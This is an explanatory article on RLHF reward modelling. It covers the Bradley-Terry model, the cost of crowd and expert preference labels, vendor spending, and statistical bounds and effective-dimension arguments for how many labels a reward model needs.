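# The cost of human preference labels in RLHF, and statistical methods that reduce the number needed

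## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, is fitted to many thousands of these choices and learns to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work starts from, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what a user asks. The paper's annotators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3,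 which has 175 billion.

Comparing answers is easier than checking them with a program or writing good ones by hand. A program can check a sum, but not whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, and writing a good example letter takes skill and time. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that judging two answers takes far less ability than writing the better one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Language models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt with its two candidate responses is a *comparison*, and the annotator's choice is a *preference label*. Such a label carries at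 most one bit of information (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025, *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*). It shows which response the annotator preferred, but not why or by how much.

### Three steps, and where people enter

Training starts from a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of text from the web. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model trains to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

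The second step produces the *reward model*, which scores responses. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

In the third step the language model, now called the *policy* (the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions, here responses), writes answers to fresh prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

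$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi$ produces, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it stood after the first step. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all.

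People therefore contribute demonstrations in the first step and preference labels in the second. In the third step, the policy learns about human preferences only through the reward model. If the reward model wrongly favors long answers, for example, the policy's answers will become too long, and the KL penalty will limit this effect but not prevent it.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and then added a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, relied mainly on checkable tasks and used preference reward models for general behaviour in its last stage. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and merge them into one. Human preference labels are still used,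 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company uses crowd workers for.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how a score produces a choice. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

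$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference in scores. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so about 73 out of 100 annotators would choose Ramaphosa. A difference of 1 is probably too small for a plain factual error. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Two responses with equal scores split the annotators evenly.

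The model uses the same scores for all annotators, and it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert adds in his lecture that preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is asked. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, he describes Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use. The logistic curve is also a choice. Replacing it with the cumulative normal distribution gives the older Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Yao and colleagues prove their results for a family of models that includes both.

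Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that getting the curve right matters less than one might expect. In their view, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true score will do, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as a substitute. Their argument is fair if the scores are used only to pick the best of several responses, but it is weaker for the PPO objective above, which balances average reward against drift, because stretching the scores changes the resulting policy.

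### Features and a linear head

A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it needs a description of each response, which usually comes from a language model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token, and it uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. Removing the prediction step leaves a *feature map* $\phi(x,y)$, which represents a prompt $x$ and response $y$ by $d$ numbers. These are usually the numbers at the final token of the response, by which point the model has processed the whole text.

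The dimension $d$ is large. Liu and colleagues give 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. A *linear head* then converts the list to a single score by giving each feature a weight:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)=\theta_1\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x,y).$$

For example, suppose there are three features, with weights $(0.5,-0.5,0.2)$. If the Ramaphosa answer has features $(2,0,1)$ and the Zuma answer has $(1,1,1)$, their scores are $1.0+0+0.2=1.2$ and $0.5-0.5+0.2=0.2$, as before.

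Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the feature map as known and fixed and estimate only the $d$ weights. Yao and colleagues do the same. Both papers mention in a footnote that InstructGPT's builders also trained the feature map, which meant adjusting all six billion parameters of the network. Fixing the feature map makes exact theorems possible, but the label counts derived this way are for fitting a head on frozen features, and only experiments can show how well they apply to a fully trained network.

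### Fitting the weights

Given $n$ labelled comparisons, the standard approach is maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the labels that annotators actually gave are most probable. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response in a pair, $y_l$ for the other, and

$$z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$$

for the difference between their features. Under Bradley-Terry the probability of label $i$ is $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$. Multiplying over all labels, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss to minimise:

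$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\theta^{\top}z_i\big).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers, with feature differences as the inputs and no intercept. Statisticians can therefore apply a century of results on regression (penalties, confidence intervals, the design of experiments) with small changes.

In the three-feature example, $z=(1,-1,0)$ and the current model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73. A full gradient descent step on that label's loss adds $(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z))\,z$, or $0.27\times(1,-1,0)$, to the weights. This moves them from $(0.5,-0.5,0.2)$ to about $(0.77,-0.77,0.2)$ and raises the predicted probability to 0.82. If the annotator had picked Zuma, the step would have been $0.73\times(-1,1,0)$, which is larger because the model gave that choice a lower probability.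 If the original weights were already correct, the first label made them worse. A single label is mostly noise, so it takes the average over many labels to bring the weights close to their true values.

The third weight did not change because both answers have the same value on the third feature. This comparison therefore gives no information about that weight, no matter how many people label the pair.

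Pairs also differ in how much information they provide. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings correspond to between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily in the information they carry. Nine responses have $9!$ possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most $\log_2 9!\approx 18.5$ bits, even though it yields 36 pairs. Anyone comparing label counts across papers has to check whether $n$ stands for prompts, rankings or pairs.

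### What the labels leave open

Since the likelihood depends only on differences between scores, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a more general proposition, that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. For example, raising all scores for poetry prompts by 5 and lowering all scores for coding prompts by 3 would not affect any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Scores of 1.2 for a poem and 0.2 for a program therefore do not show that the poem is the better piece of work.

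Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt does not change how the optimal policy chooses among them. Fitting a reward model still requires choosing one of these equivalent functions. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, while Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and bound the length of the weight vector.

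The bound on the weights also keeps the maximum likelihood estimate finite. When there are more features than labels, some set of weights will usually predict every label correctly. Scaling up those weights always raises the likelihood, so there is no finite solution unless the weights are constrained.

The unit of the scores is also partly a convention. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an annotator's choice depends on the score difference divided by a noise level, so consistent annotators judging small differences in quality can produce the same data as inconsistent annotators judging large ones.

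### The same labels without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the policy without a separate reward model. The objective in the third step has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives a sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the response. The other, $\beta\log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, and the resulting difference can be used in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the comparisons, minimising the same logistic loss with $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability ratios in place of the difference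 in scores. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. It saves computation and a good deal of engineering, but it does not by itself reduce the number of labels needed, because it fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons.

### Quality for a given number of labels

There are two common ways to measure how good a fitted reward model is. Theorists use the average squared error in the score differences, $\frac1n\sum_i\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top z_i\big)^2$, where $\theta^*$ are the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the estimate. Practitioners, who don't know $\theta^*$, measure how often the model correctly predicts labels it was not trained on. In a test that split the annotators into five groups, InstructGPT's reward models had an accuracy of 72.4% for annotators whose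 labels were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting human labels has a ceiling below 100% because annotators disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If they all share the same underlying scores and every comparison is equally hard, each annotator picks the better response about 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match their labels equally often. If instead annotators choose at random on some comparisons and all agree on the rest, a perfect model would match 72.6% of the labels. The reported accuracy of 72.4% could therefore be close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

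If there is a gap, more labels would narrow it. But every label takes a person's time, and in the classical theory the number required grows in proportion to $d$, which is in the thousands. The practical problem is to train a reward model of the same quality with fewer labels.

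## What preference labels cost

The cost of a set of preference labels depends on the number of comparisons, the number of annotators who judge each one, the time a judgement takes and the annotators' pay. A vendor that recruits and manages the annotators adds its own margin. One round of collection therefore costs

$$C=n\times a\times\frac{\tau\,w}{60}\times v,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $a$ the number of annotators per comparison, $\tau$ the minutes per label, $w$ the hourly pay, and $v$ the buyer's price divided by the annotator's pay.

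Suppose a team wants one label on each of 10,000 comparisons, each label takes three minutes, and the vendor charges 1.5 times what it pays annotators. If annotators earn \$20 an hour, a label costs \$1.50 and the round of labeling costs \$15,000. If they are lawyers earning \$400 an hour, a label costs \$30 and the round costs \$300,000. Teams usually need several rounds, so the total can be several times higher.

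### Labels from trained generalists

Few teams publish what they paid. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, reports that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) gives label prices for a family of open reward models. People labelled a small share of the comparisons, and AI labelled the rest. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Each label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost \$0.10 to \$0.70.

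At that pace, nine months yields roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, costing between about \$8,000 and \$84,000. The paper also reports "fewer than 500K" human-verified pairs, but this is a loose upper limit, far above the total implied by the weekly pace.

Other teams should expect to pay more, because some of the Skywork researchers labelled comparisons themselves without pay. The annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and threw out those they could not decide. Language models had already checked many of the answers. At \$0.70 per label, an annotator who takes five minutes on each earns only \$8.40 an hour. For planning, Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume \$0.50 for a human label and \$0.05 for an AI label that uses human labels as examples.

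Paying for more time per label can be worthwhile. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For another, they also had a language model's notes on what the user wanted and how to judge the responses. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI assistants. The reward model's average benchmark score, 71.0 at the start, rose by 0.4, 1.1 and 3.2 points respectively. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way.

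### Expert labels

Expert labels cost far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to \$400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, \$170 for condensed matter physicists and up to \$120 for software engineers. Rates vary widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, showed rates on 4 December 2026 for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from \$24 an hour at Volga Partners to \$300 at Surge AI.

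The buyer also pays the vendor's margin. Mercor, a large supplier of experts to AI companies, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of its finances by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. If that share applies to every job, a laboratory pays about \$1.50 for each dollar the expert earns. A five-minute comparison would then cost about \$15 from the software engineer, \$21 from the physicist and \$50 from the attorney, which is between 20 and 70 times the highest Skywork price. These estimates are rough because job advertisements list the pay offered, not how long a comparison takes. A contract that an attorney has to read in full could easily take half an hour, which would raise the price to \$300 a label.

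Experts also do much work besides comparing answers. A 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a copywriter who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. At \$45 an hour, the minimum in the advertisement she first saw, a three-hour task costs \$135 in pay and about \$200 with the vendor's margin. This is expensive compared with a preference label, but an AI grader can apply the same criteria to any number of answers, while a preference label covers only one pair.

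### Contracts, rounds and waste

Most buyers cannot order labels one at a time. Lambert describes a small contract as worth about \$500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. That would buy a million labels at \$0.50 each, or 25,000 at \$20. The buyer uses the early weeks to calibrate the instructions and expects to discard a larger share of those batches. It hopes to see the data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week.

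Discarded batches raise the cost of each usable label. If the six deliveries are equal in size and the team cannot use the first two, each usable label costs \$30 at a list price of \$20. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

Time is also a constraint, because vendors book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team that discovers late that it needs different comparisons may not get them. The responses being compared should also come from a recent version of the model, or a closely related model, because models' writing styles differ. This is one reason developers collect comparisons in rounds. Meta collected them in 14 rounds for Llama 2.

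### What laboratories spend in total

Public figures for laboratories' spending cover all human data, so they give only an upper limit on spending on preference labels. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an investigation for The Verge, reports that there are no good statistics on human data spending. Investors and industry insiders gave rough estimates of over \$10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies.

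Individual vendors' revenues are better documented. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at \$614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models. In a separate article, The Information reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning AI training revenue at an annual rate of nearly \$1 billion, up from \$550 million in January.

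The vendor figures for 2025 total much less than \$10 billion. Mercor's growth rate implies revenue of about \$360 million that year, and Scale AI expected \$2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Kang quotes in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Other vendors and the laboratories' own staff may account for part of the difference, but the \$10 billion estimate could also be too high. Kang estimates that human data for the later stages of training costs more than the computation.

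Part of the money pays for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and software a model practises on. ForkLog puts OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments combined at about \$1 billion in 2025 and \$8 billion by 2030. Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments alone within a year, according to a September 2025 report cited by Epoch AI.

### How far annotators agree

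A label's price is hard to interpret without knowing its accuracy, which can be measured using a careful annotator's label as the reference. If another annotator matches the reference with probability $q$ and otherwise gives the opposite label, with independent mistakes, then a label with $q=1$ is as good as the reference and one with $q=0.5$ is no better than a coin toss. Between these two points, a label's value is roughly proportional to $(2q-1)^2$.

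If the two possible labels are written as $+1$ and $-1$, mistakes multiply the average label by $2q-1$ but leave the variance of the labels about the same. Dividing by $2q-1$ corrects the average but multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1/(2q-1)^2$, so the team needs $1/(2q-1)^2$ times as many labels to offset the increase. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this rule is exact when the two responses are equally good. It overstates the value of inaccurate labels when one response is clearly better. If 95% of careful annotators would pick the same response, a label with $q=0.75$ carries about 0.06 of the information in a reference label, while the rule gives 0.25.

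A team can estimate this quantity without any reference labels. Two annotators of accuracy $q$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement}=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad 2\times\text{agreement}-1=(2q-1)^2.$$

For InstructGPT's annotators, who agreed 72.6% of the time, this gives $2\times0.726-1\approx0.45$. By this measure, each label carried a little under half the signal of a reference label. The estimate fails when annotators make the same mistakes. If they all prefer the longer answer, they will agree often, but their labels will be no more accurate.

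Liu, Zeng and colleagues instead measured how often new labels matched the project's own verified human labels. The comparisons were either objective, such as questions of fact, or subjective.

| Source of the new labels | Objective: match | Objective: signal | Subjective: match | Subjective: signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 0.38 | 76% | 0.27 |
| AI without human guidance | 75% | 0.25 | 63% | 0.07 |

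The values in the signal columns come from applying the $(2q-1)^2$ rule to the match rates. The people who produced the verified labels could use AI tools, so some of the gap between their labels and those of unaided people may reflect this difference in method rather than mistakes. The AI labels came from a mix of 2024 and 2025 models, and newer models would probably do better.

### Repeated labels or new comparisons

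For training a reward model, it is usually a poor use of the budget to correct annotators' mistakes by having several of them label each comparison and taking a majority vote. Suppose each label is correct with probability $q=0.75$ and the team can afford three labels. One label carries $(2\times0.75-1)^2=0.25$ units of information, so three labels on three different pairs carry 0.75.

If all three labels go to the same pair, the majority is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

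$$0.75^3+3\times0.75^2\times0.25\approx0.84.$$

The vote then carries $(2\times0.84-1)^2\approx0.47$, or about 37% less than the three separate labels. Keeping the vote counts, so that a 3–0 result weighs more than a 2–1 result, raises the value only to about 0.52. The value for a single pair cannot exceed 1, however many annotators vote on it. New pairs also vary the features, which repeated votes cannot do.

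This calculation assumes that new pairs are free, which is nearly true when a language model writes the responses to prompts the team already has. If an expert has to write each prompt, a new pair may cost more than a label. At $q=0.75$, three votes per pair are better value than one when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it once. Repeated labels are also useful for measuring agreement on a small sample and for establishing which answers in a test set are right.

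### Crowd labels or expert labels

The same rule applies when comparing cheap labels with expensive ones. In this example, crowd workers match the reference label 65% of the time and experts 85% of the time.

| | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy $q$ | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Price per label | \$0.50 | \$20 |
| Signal per label, $(2q-1)^2$ | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Price per unit of signal | about \$5.60 | about \$41 |

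An expert label carries more than five times the signal of a crowd label but costs 40 times as much, so the same signal costs about seven times as much from experts. The assumed price of \$20 per expert label is not high. After the vendor's margin, it buys about seven minutes from the software engineer at the top advertised rate, or two minutes from the attorney. The assumed crowd accuracy of 0.65 is also low. Two workers with that accuracy would agree only 54.5% of the time, far less often than InstructGPT's annotators did.

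Expert labels would cost no more per unit of signal than crowd labels only if experts charged about \$2.70 a label or the crowd's accuracy fell below about 0.56. Even experts who never made a mistake would cost \$20 per unit of signal. If the crowd's errors are random, the team should buy crowd labels, because the errors will average out.

Systematic errors do not average out. Suppose one answer about a drug dose is fluent and wrong, the other is terse and right, and 65% of crowd workers prefer the fluent one. Their accuracy on such comparisons is then 0.35, and collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher. The $(2q-1)^2$ rule gives 0.09 for accuracies of both 0.35 and 0.65, because labels that are usually wrong are just as informative to anyone who knows to reverse them, but a team with only crowd labels does not know when to do so.

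A small sample of expert labels can show whether the crowd is usually wrong on a type of comparison. Suppose experts with an accuracy of 0.85 label 50 comparisons of one type for \$1,000. A single crowd label should match the expert's about 60% of the time if the crowd's accuracy is 0.65, and about 40% of the time if it is 0.35. With 50 comparisons the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the sample will usually show which accuracy is right. The team can then pay for expert labels on the types of comparison where the crowd is usually wrong, and keep buying crowd labels for the rest.

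### Judgements that still need people

Many judgements no longer need either group, because models are now also trained on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI traces the recent wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems, and notes that laboratories have since widened the range of tasks.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators at labelling mathematics and code, and usually cheaper for checking facts when the models could search the web. For comparisons too specialised for the annotators, the researchers considered AI with tools the only practical option for a team unwilling to pay experts.

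Financial analyses and advertising copy have no objective test, as 凤凰网 points out, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) notes that each label may need expert knowledge and careful thought in medical assistance and other areas where mistakes are dangerous. People also write prompts and difficult new tasks, which Lambert calls the other main use of human data today. He adds that nobody outside the labs knows the balance of human and AI preference labels used to train the latest models.

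Comparisons that depend on tone, level of detail or caution also still need people. About a quarter of the comparisons in the Skywork data were subjective, and AI labels without human guidance did worst on these. People found them hard too, and at the match rates above, a team needs about 40% more unaided human labels on them than on objective comparisons to get the same signal.

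## How many labels a reward model needs when it has thousands of features

In the classical theory, the number of labels a reward model needs grows in proportion to its number of features $d$, so a team whose model has thousands of features would have to buy hundreds of thousands of labels, at \$0.50 or \$20 each. Yao and colleagues start from this argument and add that $d$ is often far larger than the number of labels available. The mathematics is correct, but working reward models have needed far fewer labels than it seems to require.

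### The error and the Gram matrix

The average squared error in the score differences can be rewritten with a single matrix:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}z_i\big)^2=(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_iz_i^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the *Gram matrix*. Its eigenvectors are the separate directions in which the paired responses differ, and its eigenvalues measure how much they differ in each direction.

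Two comparisons with feature differences $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ have a Gram matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A mistake of 0.5 in the first weight adds 0.25 to the error. A mistake in the third weight adds nothing, however large it is, because neither pair of responses differs in the third feature. The Gram matrix depends only on the prompts and responses, so a team can compute it before paying for any labels.

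### The rate and its proof

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied $d$ items, each with its own score, and proved that

$$c_1\frac{d}{n}\;\le\;\inf_{\hat\theta}\,\sup_{\theta^*}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big]\;\le\;c_2\frac{d}{n}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The middle expression is the minimax error: the error of the best possible method on the weights that are hardest for it. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how noisy the labels are and how large the score differences can be, but not on $d$ or $n$. Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to arbitrary feature vectors, which is the case that matters for a reward model. Doubling the number of features doubles the labels needed, and so does halving the error.

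The upper bound comes from comparing the curvature of the loss with the noise in the labels. Suppose no score difference exceeds 2. Each label then contributes curvature of at least $\gamma=\sigma(2)(1-\sigma(2))\approx0.105$ along its own $z_i$, so moving the weights away from $\theta^*$ by $\Delta$ raises the loss by at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\Delta$, apart from the effect of the slope at $\theta^*$. That slope would be zero with unlimited labels, but with $n$ labels it is random, and each of the $d$ directions adds at most $1/(4n)$ to its expected squared size, for a total of at most $d/(4n)$. The maximum-likelihood estimate can't have a higher loss than $\theta^*$, so the slope must lower the loss by at least as much as the curvature raises it. This limits how far the estimate can be from $\theta^*$ and gives an expected error of at most $d/(\gamma^2n)$.

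For $\gamma=0.105$, the constant $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91, which overestimates the error. The standard large-sample formula for logistic regression gives an error between $4d/n$ and about $9.5d/n$ for such data. The factor of 4 applies when every comparison is nearly even.

The lower bound comes from counting how many weight vectors the labels would have to distinguish. Shah and colleagues construct these vectors using $d$ switches, each of which moves the weights slightly one way or the other. They pick a set of switch settings in which any two differ in a fixed share of the switches. The size of this set grows exponentially with $d$, so identifying the true setting takes an amount of information proportional to $d$. If a score difference changes by 0.1 between two settings, the probability that annotators prefer the first response might be 50% under one and 52.5% under the other, and a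 single label then provides only about 0.002 bits for distinguishing them. For a change of $\delta$, the information from $n$ labels is proportional to $n\delta^2$. When $n\delta^2$ is small compared with $d$, no method can reliably find the true setting, and its squared error will be of the order of $\delta^2$. The largest $\delta^2$ for which this holds is proportional to $d/n$, and so is the lower bound on the squared error.

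Asking annotators for numerical ratings instead of comparisons does not avoid the problem. Shah and colleagues show that the error depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way for ratings as for comparisons, with a different constant. They also ran seven tasks with 100 workers each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than comparisons derived from ratings in six of the tasks and took less time in all seven.

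### Label counts for real models

The table gives the number of labels needed for an error of 0.01, first with a constant of 1 and then with the more realistic 4. The dimensions are those Liu and colleagues list for each model's last layer.

| Model | $d$ | Labels at $d/n=0.01$ | Labels at $4d/n=0.01$ | Cost of the larger number at \$0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 76,800 | 307,200 | \$153,600 |
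| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 409,600 | 1,638,400 | \$819,200 |
| LLaMA 70B | 8,192 | 819,200 | 3,276,800 | \$1.6 million |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 1,228,800 | 4,915,200 | \$2.5 million |

At \$20 a label, the 7B model would cost about \$33 million.

An error of 0.01 is a strict target. It means score differences are typically off by 0.1, which changes a predicted preference of 73% by about two percentage points. If an error of 0.25 is acceptable, so that differences are typically off by 0.5, the 7B model needs about 66,000 labels instead of 1.6 million.

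### Directions in which responses vary

The minimax rate applies to the weights that are hardest to estimate, and the true weights may be much easier. For example, if only a few features affect the reward, a method that exploits this needs far fewer labels.

The rate also counts features that may not matter for the data at hand. Yao and colleagues point out that their lower bound depends on the rank of the Gram matrix, which is the number of directions with a non-zero eigenvalue, and the upper-bound argument works the same way. If the feature differences of a 7B model all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 would replace 4,096 in the rate. A low rank does not reduce the number of labels needed if it is low only because the dataset is small. 1,000 comparisons cannot cover more than 1,000 directions, and new pairs will differ in directions that the dataset missed.

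Rank is a crude count, however. A direction with an eigenvalue of one billionth counts as much as the most important one, and real features will rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero. Statisticians therefore use the *effective dimension*. It applies when the loss includes a penalty proportional to $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector, which pulls the weights towards zero. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix,

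$$d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}.$$

A direction adds nearly one to $d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)$ if its eigenvalue is much larger than $\lambda$, and nearly zero if it is much smaller. In the upper-bound argument, $d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)$ replaces $d$ in the noise term. The penalty also shrinks weights that should be large, which adds a bias of up to about $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues includes the same bias term but keeps the full $d$.

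Suppose $d=4{,}096$, the eigenvalues are $\mu_i=1/i^2$, and $\lambda=0.0001$. Each term is then $1/(1+(i/100)^2)$, so the first direction counts as 0.9999, the hundredth as 0.5 and the thousandth as 0.01. The sum is about 154, and the first 100 directions contribute 78 of it. With a constant of 4, reducing the error from noise to 0.01 takes about 62,000 labels instead of 1.6 million. If the true weight vector has length 1, the bias adds at most about 0.0001. If it has length 10, the bias could reach 0.01 and double the error.

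The saving depends heavily on how fast the eigenvalues fall. With $\mu_i=1/i$ and the same penalty, the effective dimension is about 3,400, and the team saves only a sixth of the labels. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, but they report no measurements. A team can check this for its own data by computing the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix from unlabelled pairs.

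Even in the favourable case, the effective dimension grows as labels are added. With more labels, a team can use a smaller penalty $\lambda$, which reduces the bias but lets the model fit more directions. For eigenvalues of $1/i^2$, the best choice of $\lambda$ makes the error fall in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $n^{-1}$, so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

### Fully trained networks

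Developers usually train the whole network, not just the head, but using the number of trainable parameters as $d$ is clearly the wrong way to apply the theorem. InstructGPT's reward model has six billion parameters, so it would have needed 600 billion labels for an error of 0.01. Its developers had 33,000 rankings, and the model predicted annotators' choices nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

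*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) gives 4,096 as the width of that reward model's last layer, which is a more sensible value for $d$. Using this value still treats the features as fixed, although training can improve them. Full training probably works because it starts from a language model that already represents much of what people care about, and a short run changes the network only slightly. The minimax bound, by contrast, covers every weight vector up to a given length. For neural networks trained on preferences, *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) derives error bounds that adapt to the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs or parameters.

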